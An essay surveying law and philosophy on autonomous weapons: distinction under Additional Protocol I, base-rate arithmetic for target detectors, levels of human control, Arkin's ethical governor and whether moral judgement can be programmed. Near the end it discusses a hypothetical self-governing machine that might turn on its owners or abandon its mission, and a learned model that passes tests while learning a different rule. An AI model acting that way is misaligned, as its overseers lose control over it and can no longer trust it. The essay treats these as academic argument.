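Article 41 protects enemies who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. They include prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they do not keep fighting or try to escape. The article covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a soldier who carelessly overlooks raised hands has no excuse. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, notes in its summary of the law that a force also may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

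Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are military, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If they still doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one.

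All these duties fall on people. The treaty restricts which missiles people may use and where, but it does not require a missile to tell fighters from civilians.

### One detector in two places

A hypothetical detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters it scans and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilians for fighters. Testers have confirmed both figures, and the software is deterministic.

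Suppose an army uses a weapon to scan a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It flags 95 of the fighters, but also 2 per cent of the 9,900 civilians, or 198 people. Only 95 of the 293 people it flags, or 32 per cent, are fighters.

The army then moves the detector to a stretch of front where 9,000 of every 10,000 contacts are hostile. There it flags 8,550 hostile contacts and 20 harmless ones, and 99.8 per cent of its flags are right.

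The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of fighters that the detector flags, f is the share of civilians that it wrongly flags, and p is the share of fighters among everyone it scans. Changing only p gives these results for 10,000 people:

| Fighters among those scanned | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
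|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 20 | 99.8% |

The detector is equally predictable in both places. Before switching it on in the town, the commander can accurately forecast that it will flag about 198 civilians. But a flag there falls far short of reasonable certainty that the person is a fighter, so under Article 50 the commander would have to treat each flagged person as a civilian until other evidence removed the doubt.

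To make 99 per cent of the flags in the town correct, engineers would have to cut wrongful flags from 2 per cent of civilians to about one civilian in 10,000, without missing any more fighters.

Checking again helps only if the second check can give a different result from the first. A second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm about 90 of the flagged fighters and only four of the flagged civilians, so 96 per cent of the people flagged twice would be fighters. Running the original detector again on the same pictures would confirm all 293 flags.

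The real figures for the town would probably be worse. The example assumes the two error rates stay the same everywhere, but fighters in a town may dress like civilians, and civilians there carry tools and bags that look like weapons from a distance.

### Intent and context

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses his own mistake to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 his platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

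Ramos accepts that software which combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting a machine make the decision.

His story does not clearly support that conclusion, since a human with good information and experienced soldiers made the wrong decision that day. It does show that several agreeing reports may not be enough for positive identification. The reports may not have been independent, because soldiers who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to assume distant movement is the enemy. A machine that fired whenever all its inputs agreed would have made the same mistake.

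He makes a stronger argument by comparing settings. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. He argues that soldiers judge which it is by considering intent, behaviour and context, whereas computers only compare patterns of pixels with patterns they have learned.

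If a child playing and a child planting a bomb produce the same picture, a deterministic program that has only the picture must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A soldier with only the picture could do no better. Any advantage comes from having more information, such as what the child was doing a minute earlier or whether the neighbours have suddenly left the street.

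Ramos also thinks machines cannot replace human judgement in close combat, however much data or computing power they get. This is harder to establish, because engineers can give a machine longer recordings, sound and earlier reports, and nobody can say in advance how much that would help. It is also unclear whether rules or training could ever capture the judgement itself. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), a briefing by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman for a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, treats situational awareness as a condition of lawful autonomous action by humans and machines alike, which the humans on the ridge in Khowst did not meet either. Her wording leaves open whether a machine could ever meet it.

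Some other critics, including the philosopher Robert Sparrow, share Ramos's view that the setting matters. Sparrow thinks autonomous targeting is ethically problematic even where it works well, but he concedes in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for it in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged. The sea and the sky are not always such domains. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was flying over the sea, and the Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down was in airspace that planners had carefully organised.

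### The reply that the law governs uses of weapons

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the critics hold weapons to a requirement that the law places on the people who use them. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and no treaty requires it to. The person who fires it has to make the distinction, and Wood thinks the same is true of the person who launches an autonomous weapon.

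He applies this first to surrender. Critics say that machines cannot recognise surrender because they cannot read minds, but Article 41 requires the soldier to express the intention clearly. Recognised signs include laying down weapons and raising both hands, or waving a white flag. He says that machines can recognise such patterns and cites claims that some South Korean sentry systems already do.

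This is a good answer for a weapon with a camera, facing soldiers who can raise their hands. It doesn't help the crew of a radar station when a missile is homing in on the station's signal, because the missile cannot detect a white flag.

Wounded soldiers are harder to identify. Wood relies on a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, that judges should assess commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and see that he has dropped his rifle, but a pilot flying over the trench cannot, so the infantryman must meet a higher legal standard. Wood argues that the standard for an autonomous weapon depends on how far the weapon is from the fighting and what its sensors can detect.

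Taken alone, that argument would encourage forces to use crude sensors, because they could reduce their duty to spare the wounded by buying weapons that cannot detect them. Article 57 would not prevent this, because its rule on choosing weapons protects civilians, not wounded soldiers. In a footnote on the ban on fighting to leave no survivors, Wood concludes that an autonomous weapon needs at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its users limit it in another way, for example to a single strike that cannot kill people it has already wounded.

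Where fighters dress like civilians, Wood suggests that the weapon should hold its fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. A cautiously programmed weapon might fire only at armed people who are aiming at friendly troops or protected people. It would not fire at a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by telephone, and Wood accepts this limitation.

Such a rule could make even the detector much more usable in the town. Suppose that under the stricter rule it flags only 20 of the 100 fighters and one civilian. About 95 per cent of its flags would then be right. The other 80 fighters would go free for the moment, so soldiers nearby might die. As Arkin argued, an uncrewed weapon can hold its fire more easily than a frightened sentry can. But the weapon would still mistake a shopkeeper for a fighter if he aimed at a friendly soldier in plain clothes whom he took for a robber.

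### Mistakes that a commander can foresee

Wood makes his argument about foreseeable mistakes with an imaginary attack on an enemy headquarters in a city. The building is full of soldiers but also contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in an office next door. Wood assumes the headquarters is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

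The commander has a guided bomb and an armed autonomous drone. The bomb would kill everyone in the building and might hurt people next door. The drone recognises military clothing very reliably but is worse at recognising weapons, and may mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The commander therefore expects the drone to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians.

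Wood rejects the objection that the drone attacks those civilians, whereas the bomb kills them only as a side effect. He argues that the drone makes no choices of its own, that the commander has directed both weapons at the same military objective, and that the bomb is even less able to tell a cleaner from a soldier. Since commanders must minimise civilian harm, Wood concludes that the commander would have to use the drone, and that bombing the building instead would be illegal, unless another military reason ruled out the drone.

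Wood is right that civilians gain nothing from a rule that favours the bomb, but the drone looks good partly because the bomb is the only alternative. If soldiers could enter the building, or a pilot could check each target through the drone's camera, more cleaners might survive, and Article 57 would favour that method if it was feasible. The commander could also make better use of knowing the drone's faults. By Wood's own account, the drone finds the soldiers by their clothing, and its mistakes about mops come from its weapon recognition. If the crew can switch that off, the drone should still find every soldier, and Article 57 would seem to require the crew to switch it off.

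The argument also depends on the target being a single building. A commander who released the drone over the whole town to look for fighters could not call the town a military objective. Article 51 even forbids bombarding several clearly separate military targets in a populated area as if they were one. In the town, each flagged person would be a separate target, and the commander would know that most of the flags were wrong.

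Wood (2024) had already discussed foreseeable mistakes in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, using the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in front of them. These missiles generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. Wood says that a missile launched where civilian transmitters are on the air will "predictably misbehave", and he blames the user for negligence. As with the detector, the same behaviour is acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. But the user also has to know where the civilian transmitters are, which no test of the missile can reveal.

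### Unpredictability and due care

Wood's reply works only if commanders can foresee the mistakes. But according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue in *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that autonomous weapons will be inherently unpredictable and so could not count as discriminate.

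Due care is an idea from just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when and how people may fight. It requires attackers who do not intend to kill civilians to also try to avoid killing them, even at some risk to themselves. Article 57 contains a similar duty of "constant care". To take care, people need some idea of what might go wrong. A commander who knows that a drone mistakes mops for rifles can keep it away from cleaners. But if nobody knows what the drone will mistake for a rifle, even a commander who tries hard to be careful may achieve very little, because nobody can tell which precautions to take.

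Wood answers that Blanchard and Taddeo's conclusion depends on a narrow definition of autonomous weapons, which covers only those with learning or other abilities that eventually make them unpredictable. He uses the usual, broader definition, which includes many very predictable weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that nobody could adequately test a weapon that changes its own programming in the field, so it would fail the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires and breach Article 51. They say a definition that requires this ability makes autonomous weapons illegal before any debate begins.

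But this may be a misreading of the definition. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its internal states, and "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules". So the definition allows learning but does not require it. A gun that records which aircraft it has tracked changes its internal state, but its rules stay fixed. On this reading, the definition does not make every autonomous weapon illegal. It also does not show that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable, so Blanchard and Taddeo need further evidence about particular weapons and settings.

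Their later paper with two colleagues, *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues), describes predictability as a spectrum and advises against judging it in isolation. Like Wallach, they would sometimes accept a highly unpredictable weapon if it could do very little harm. They adapt a method from climate science that combines the hazard with who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what others can do in response. The detector is the same hazard in the town and at the front, but far more civilians are exposed to it in the town.

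This approach is quite close to Wood's. He too says that a weapon has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, and that commanders may use a less predictable weapon on fewer missions. The remaining disagreement is about how often commanders will know enough. They often will for a missile that follows simple rules over an empty plain, but Wood's confidence is harder to justify for a learned classifier in a crowded town.

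Predictability therefore helps a commander protect civilians by choosing where and when to use a weapon, but it does not make the weapon better at telling civilians from fighters. A commander who knows that the detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians can keep it out of the town, but it would still flag civilians at that rate wherever the commander used it.

A weapon can also tell fighters from civilians well without being easy to predict. Wood's article on reliability mentions military dogs, which can be highly reliable even though nobody can inspect their reasoning. A learned classifier that wrongly flagged one civilian in 10,000, for reasons nobody understood, might be safer in the town than a simple rule that everyone understood but wrongly flagged one in 50. The classifier's users would know roughly how many mistakes to expect but not which people it would mistake for fighters,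 so a commander could not use it to work out which civilians were most at risk and warn or move them.

### When the situation changes after launch

A commander who separates fighters from civilians by choosing where to use a weapon has to make that choice before the weapon attacks. The longer the weapon operates, the more the place can change. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. A radar may be in an empty field at launch, but five hours later the enemy may have driven it into a school playground. The weapon then attacks the radar, as its users predicted, but they did not expect the radar to be at a school.

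Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that civilians will enter the area in any ten-minute period, regardless of what happened before. For a weapon that finishes within ten minutes, the risk is 1 per cent. Over nine hours, which is 54 such periods, the risk rises to 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. The weapon remains just as predictable throughout, but by the end the commander's knowledge of the area is nine hours old.

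The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 applies once a problem becomes apparent, which cannot happen if nobody is watching. An army could hardly claim to take constant care if it avoided learning about changes it could monitor. The launch would be easier to defend if the commander could call the weapon back or had limited it to a short search over a small area, as Directive 3000.09 envisages.

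Designers could also program the weapon to break off an attack if its camera detects a bus or a crowd. That would deal with the changes they had thought of, provided the camera recognised them.

Surrender is a harder test, because people's legal status can change during the attack. In the article on reliability, Wood suggests that a force could arguably send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench if it strictly limited their time and area, since it could lawfully shell the same trench. Nearly everyone in the trench is a soldier, so the drones would make few mistakes about who is a civilian. But suppose ten of 100 soldiers drop their rifles and raise their hands when the drones arrive. A drone that recognises only uniforms would correctly identify all 100 as soldiers but still attack the ten whom the law now protects.

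An artillery crew miles away might never learn that anyone in the trench wanted to surrender, but the camera on a drone hovering a few metres above could show their raised hands. If engineers can make the drone recognise that gesture, the limits of artillery are a poor excuse for not doing so.

### Different control for different settings

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2019) think that the amount of human control should depend on the weapon and where it is used. They start from the widely accepted formula that all weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". The formula is easy to understand, and its vagueness helps governments talk to one another, but it does not specify what the human should do.

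They propose a set of rules that take into account what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Each rule prescribes one of five levels of control:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | When the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
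| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | If states agree, for targets that people chose during planning, or for attacks on people where there are no civilians |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can stop the attack | If states agree, for purely defensive weapons against objects |
| 5 | Selects and attacks after launch | Nothing further | Only if time and area are so limited that the choice of target is still reliably a person's |

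Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learning, circling for a long time or operating in a swarm, are reasons to choose level 1 or 2. In the proposal, predictability is therefore one of several reasons to give a machine more freedom.

In the town, the detector could be limited to suggesting targets, with an officer approving or rejecting each one. Suppose the officer checks all 293 flags and rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. That would prevent most of the mistakes, but about 20 civilians would remain among the approved targets, along with about 90 fighters, so nearly one target in five would still be a civilian. At 30 seconds a flag, the checks would take almost two and a half hours, and an officer under pressure to finish sooner might start approving whatever the detector flagged.

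Level 3 deals better with changes after launch, since someone has to look at the target shortly before the attack. That person could notice that the radar was now in a playground, or that soldiers in the trench had raised their hands. But the weapon needs a working link to its operator and has to hold its fire if the enemy jams that link. Ukrainian drone units facing Russian jamming would therefore have to abandon many attacks.

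Level 4 gives less protection because the person has to notice a mistake and stop the weapon in time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and had learned to trust the system. For a ship's gun firing at missiles, Level 4 may be the only practical option. But the proposal would require a person to choose each target in the few seconds before the missile hit, until states agreed on an exception for such guns. That may take a long time, because governments cannot yet agree on whether to negotiate a treaty.

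The proposal also depends on classifying places correctly. It treats high seas and deserts without civilians as places where a machine may select people as targets, subject to human approval. But refugees cross deserts, and fishing boats enter waters where navies do not expect them. The officer approving each target may notice them, whereas a weapon operating alone at level 5 would depend entirely on the forecast its users made before launch.

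An early version of the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile could only search for and select its own targets, within an area set by the crew. Its behaviour was no less predictable in Afghanistan than anywhere else, but the rules of engagement there required a person to choose the target. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent request to modify its missiles so that a person could do this with a laser.

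## Can moral judgement be programmed?

Under the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, people chose Brimstone's targets. For a machine to make that choice lawfully, engineers would have to give it some substitute for their judgement. In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built part of such a substitute, a prototype of his ethical governor, and tested it on a simulated drone.

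### How the ethical governor works

The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. One part of the robot's software proposes actions. When it proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal before it reaches the weapons, and can block it or change the weapon and the aim. The governor never starts an attack itself.

The governor uses a database of rules, which Arkin calls constraints. Each entry gives a rule in ordinary words and as a logical formula that the computer can evaluate. It also records the rule's origin, whether it is in force on this mission, and whether it forbids or requires an attack. The laws of war go into a long-term store protected by a two-key system, and the rules of engagement for the current mission go into a short-term store.

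One constraint forbids attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings and historic monuments. Under its formula, the robot may not fire if it has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

The rule, as stated in words, forbids attacking the building, but the formula that encodes it forbids attacking anyone near the building. This protects the building better and also gives enemy soldiers a safe place to stand. The programmers also had to decide how close counts as "near", since the rule in words does not mention distance. Encoding even this short rule therefore required them to make at least two judgements of their own.

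When the robot's software proposes an attack, the check runs as follows:

1. The sensors put each possible target in a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a measure of certainty. The governor continues only if the certainty is above a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. Software turns the sensor data, the map and the orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
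3. The governor compares these statements with every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible.
4. It looks for an active obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. If it finds one, it estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a way to reduce it.

Unlike a crew under "weapons free", the robot has no choice at the fourth step. It holds its fire if no rule requires the attack. It attacks if a rule requires the attack, no rule forbids it, and the expected harm is within the limit. The robot is therefore more restrained than a soldier when its orders do not require an attack, but less free to hold back when they do.

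To estimate harm, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every position from which the drone could release that weapon and discards any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it adds up the expected damage to buildings and casualties, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

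The prototype used these limits, which the researchers invented for the demonstration:

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

An army that used the governor would have to define "low" and "high", and Statman and colleagues found that experts disagreed widely about what those terms mean.

The order in which the governor searches its options also involves a moral choice. The researchers assumed that a large guided bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and could hurt civilians within 20 feet. If four missiles worked independently, at least one would succeed 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). An officer might accept those odds to spare a bystander. The governor would not evaluate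 the four-missile option, because it starts with the bomb and stops at the first acceptable option.

### What the demonstrations tested

The simulated drone carried four Hellfires and two bombs. Its underlying software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The funeral itself played no part, so if the burial had taken place in an open field, the governor would have blocked the attack only for some other reason, such as a high estimate of civilian casualties.

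In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital or the apartments. It found one that spared both buildings and let the drone drop a bomb there, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

The software applied its rules as the programmers intended. In both scenarios the drone had already identified its targets, so the demonstrations did not test whether a real drone could recognise a muster of soldiers or an occupied taxi. Arkin's team called accurate discrimination "a major assumption" of the research, but believed engineers would eventually achieve it.

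*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, by the philosopher Don Howard, defends Arkin's standard that a robot need only outperform the average human soldier. The demonstrations could not show that a robot met this standard because they involved no soldiers and only two scenarios.

Arkin told Robohub that the logic in such systems "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases." That is plausible when the logic concerns a hospital on a map or a boundary that planners have drawn. Whether it is also true of moral judgement in general is a philosophical question.

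### The claim that judgement cannot be reduced to rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think it is not. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove. John Danaher, a legal scholar, sets out their reasoning in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write that judgement down as a complete set of principles.
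2. Nobody can write it down in that way.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

They rely for the second premise on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code was drawn up. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. On his view, a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. The fact that a man is running towards a patrol may be a reason to aim at him, but it is a reason to listen to him if he is pointing at a bomb buried in the road.

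Even philosophers who believe in general principles often say that people need judgement to apply them. A programmer could add a rule that defines "near a church" as within 200 metres, but someone has to decide whether that distance is sensible for both a ruined chapel in a town and a cathedral in a field. Further rules for those cases would raise the same question.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what moral judgement requires, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed machine could have none of these, and that this would be true "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

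Danaher considers that far too confident. He finds the second premise plausible but uncertain, and doubts that anyone could prove it firmly enough to justify a ban. He also disputes the first premise, because programmers can build a system that works out its own principles from examples.

Danaher's other criticism concerns results. A weapon can fail by misreading the facts, by carrying out a sound decision badly, or by misjudging what matters morally. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines may do better than soldiers in the first two ways. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick the wrong target 200 times and the machine 50 times. It would be hard to tell the families of the victims of the 150 extra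 mistakes that the soldier was the better choice because he understood what he was doing.

### Acting for the right reasons

The three philosophers also make a separate argument about motives. Just war theory has traditionally required a right intention, and they argue that this applies to the people who fight as well as to the governments that start wars. A machine, they say, has no moral reasons at all. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who kills only lawful targets but is unmoved by the moral reasons for sparing anyone else. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if their conduct was flawless.

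This argument would still apply to a machine that always chose correctly. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to the three philosophers, describes them as holding that deployment would be wrong even if the machines' moral decisions were as good as people's. The argument about rules would lose most of its force against a machine that never chose wrongly, because that machine would show either that programmers can capture moral judgement or that weapons can behave well without it. A critic could still say that the machine lacked judgement, but not that civilians would die because of it.

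But the argument from reasons, oddly, applies to a mine that could distinguish soldiers from children and not to an ordinary mine, because only the first would be choosing whom to kill, and on this account it would do so without the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this, but they do not conclude that armies should prefer the ordinary mine. They consider their objection a strong reason against autonomous weapons but think other reasons can outweigh it, including a large enough reduction in wrongful deaths.

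That concession makes the argument more believable but less useful to campaigners for a ban. If the machine made 150 fewer wrong attacks, that benefit would probably outweigh the objection. Defenders of these weapons can also deny that the machine chooses anything. Nathan Wood argues that the commander directs the weapon, so the commander's reasons are the ones to examine.

Purves and Jenkins later returned to the problem with Skerker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

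### Three difficulties in following the law

Arkin could reply that a robot does not need the whole of morality if it can obey the laws of war. Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, argues in *LAWS and the Law* that even this is much harder than it sounds. He agrees that reducing avoidable harm would be a very good reason to adopt such weapons. But he thinks people underestimate how hard it is to make a robot obey the law, because they understand rules so easily that they do not notice how they do it.

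Moral judgement is difficult to program partly because laws contain very different kinds of rules. Some permit, while others forbid or demand. Some name a precise condition and a precise action, much as a computer instruction does, such as an order not to attack anything north of a certain road. Others are so general that a person has to work out what they require in each new setting. For example, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians might mean waiting until a market closes on one day and changing the angle of attack on another. A soldier has to follow both kinds of rule at once.

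The meaning of legal terms also varies. For operations at sea and in the air, Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that this rule could be very strict or restrict hardly anybody, depending almost entirely on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. He cites research suggesting that people's everyday idea of what is reasonable depends on social norms, which vary between communities. Two allied air forces could therefore read the same sentence differently, and programmers would have to choose one reading or invent their own.

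Finally, moral judgement is difficult to program because people rarely apply one rule alone. They reconcile it with other rules, past cases and the purpose behind it. A 1907 treaty forbids killing or wounding members of the enemy nation "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interprets those words as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which nobody could work out from the treaty's sentence alone.

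Schieman also describes a conflict over medical vehicles. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In fights against insurgents, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be helping the wounded. Insurgents had often used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. He considers those rules legally justifiable, but notes that ambulances are protected so that they can help the wounded, and that this reason seems to cover the unmarked vehicles too.

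Arkin's governor could prohibit attacks on vehicles marked with a red cross, but that rule would still allow an attack on an unmarked van full of wounded men. Programmers could extend the rule to any vehicle giving medical care, but insurgents would soon transport rifles alongside a patient. For each new rule, the programmers have to weigh mercy against military need in advance, without seeing the vehicle.

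Schieman regards it as an empirical question whether machines will ever overcome these difficulties, since human beings manage to. His comparison is a little generous to people, though. A frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle follows a few drilled rules, and lawyers and senior officers have already done most of the work of reconciling treaties for him.

### MacIntosh and Asaro on justice

MacIntosh similarly uses the division of labour to argue that a machine needs only enough competence for its own role. Legislators write the law, judges interpret it and police officers enforce it, and nobody has to be good at all three. People also already accept that humans in those roles will sometimes fail.

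MacIntosh wants machines in legal and military roles because people are biased, tired and inconsistent. He imagines a sentencing machine that gives lighter sentences to defendants who show more remorse, after a human interviewer has rated the remorse from one to ten. He suggests that people might come to find this method good enough, even if it seems crude at first, because morality and law allow a lot of latitude. In the military version, which he calls "WebGeneral", a platoon leader would answer questions about the importance of a target and the risks to soldiers and civilians, and the program would then authorise or refuse the mission. He thinks a machine general might be easier to build than a machine soldier, since the general does not have to recognise objects in the field.

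That idea leaves much of the judgement to people. The platoon leader has to decide whether the risk to civilians is a three or a six, and the machine would then treat every six alike. Two leaders who rated the same village differently would still get different answers.

The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to any attempt to program moral judgement, because he holds that human judgement is part of what justice is. In his view, a machine could reach every correct verdict without doing justice. Asaro argues in a paper that MacIntosh cites that public morality and human dignity require humans to make decisions about life and death, and that the law should make this requirement explicit.

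MacIntosh argues that control by humans matters less than control by morality. A human general may be vengeful or exhausted, and an automated one might apply moral principles more faithfully. His argument is stronger if justice consists only in reaching the right result impartially. But people may also be owed a decision by someone who can understand what is at stake for them, which even an accurate machine would not provide.

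MacIntosh's own example of a machine judge that picks at random among defensible verdicts gives Asaro some support. MacIntosh says that people might find such a verdict entirely plausible if they did not know how the machine had reached it. But a defendant who learned that the machine had chosen the verdict at random and then looked for legal arguments to fit it would have grounds to complain, because she had expected the verdict to follow from the arguments.

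Asaro's view fits some attacks better than others. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each man in it separately, so replacing the gunners with a machine would not deprive those men of an individual judgement. Choosing a particular person to kill is more like passing sentence. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes "personality strikes", which target a known individual, from "signature strikes", which target people who may be unidentified but whose behaviour matches a pattern that officials associate with militants. In a signature strike, someone ought to ask whether the target has an innocent reason to match the pattern. As Asaro's opponents would say, a person might skip that question too, and then having a human involved adds very little.

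### Does learning from examples avoid the problem?

Programmers do not have to write out moral principles if a machine can learn from cases. Danaher uses this possibility to argue against the claim that machines need a complete moral code. MacIntosh suggests exposing a robot to people's unsystematic moral reactions and letting it copy them. Danaher also mentions copying a human brain in software, though he says this technique is in its infancy.

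Machine learning weakens the objection to rules, which assumed that engineers must state every principle. Learned systems already do many things that nobody can state as principles, so a trained model might imitate moral judgement even if McDowell is right that no set of rules captures it.

A model could pass every test without having learned what its teachers wanted. Schieman imagines a machine that has studied a large collection of lawful military actions. Deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal, but the machine might learn something that only closely resembles this rule, such as a strong tendency not to target them. The two could give the same results in every test case but different results in a case unlike any in the collection. Since nobody can read the rule out of the model's parameters, users could not be confident which one it had learned.

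Schieman also called learned systems brittle, because they did well on cases similar to their training and badly on others. He wrote this when ChatGPT was new, and models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks. This objection has therefore weakened more than his worry about not knowing what a model has learned.

Someone also has to choose the examples a model learns from. A model trained on the answers of the experts Statman and colleagues questioned might produce a single number of acceptable deaths for the enemy headquarters, which would hide how much the experts disagreed. Bellaby adds that models can magnify the biases in their data while appearing neutral.

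The wargames with language models showed how a learned tendency can fail when the wording or the setting changes, but the researchers did not score the models on the law of war. A test of legal judgement would need cases with agreed answers. Suppose lawyers agree on the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about lawful attacks, and a model gets 95 right on each of two wordings. It made ten errors in total, and each changed answer must include an error, so it changed at most ten answers. High accuracy therefore guarantees fairly high consistency on questions with right answers. But there is no agreed limit on deaths for the attack on the enemy headquarters, so the model could allow 60 on one wording and 400 on the other without making a provable mistake. A commander could learn little about the model's consistency on disputed cases from its good marks on textbook ones.

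Engineers could combine the two methods by letting a learned system propose attacks and a governor with written rules veto some of them. The ban on attacking hospitals would then be absolute and open to inspection, but the governor would still depend on a classifier to identify hospitals. If the classifier labelled a hospital as a barracks, the attack could go ahead without the software detecting a violation.

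### Bellaby's dilemma

Bellaby thinks autonomous weapons are unacceptable whether or not they can exercise judgement. He distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously, meaning without supervision, from one that has autonomy, meaning it governs itself.

The first kind is bound by its programming. It may learn and find solutions its makers never considered, but in his view it is still an extension of their will and not a full moral agent. The commanders and politicians who deploy it are therefore responsible for deaths they could neither control nor reasonably predict. He contrasts it with a soldier, who can refuse an unjust order because training and discipline are not part of "the very fabric of their being".

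A machine with autonomy could also refuse orders, but no army could rely on it. Bellaby says it would have to be able to question everything, including the value of human life and the claims of the state that built it. It might decide that both sides in a war were defending themselves and that killing its owners would do the least harm overall, or it might turn its attention from the enemy to hunger or disease.

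The dilemma assumes that there is nothing useful between these two machines, and Bellaby's standard for autonomy makes that seem more plausible than it is. Few people could meet that standard. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners does so because he takes the value of human life for granted, without first reconsidering whether it has any. Bellaby himself notes that human reflection starts from values people have because they are human. If fixed starting points rule out autonomy in a machine, they should also count against it in the soldier.

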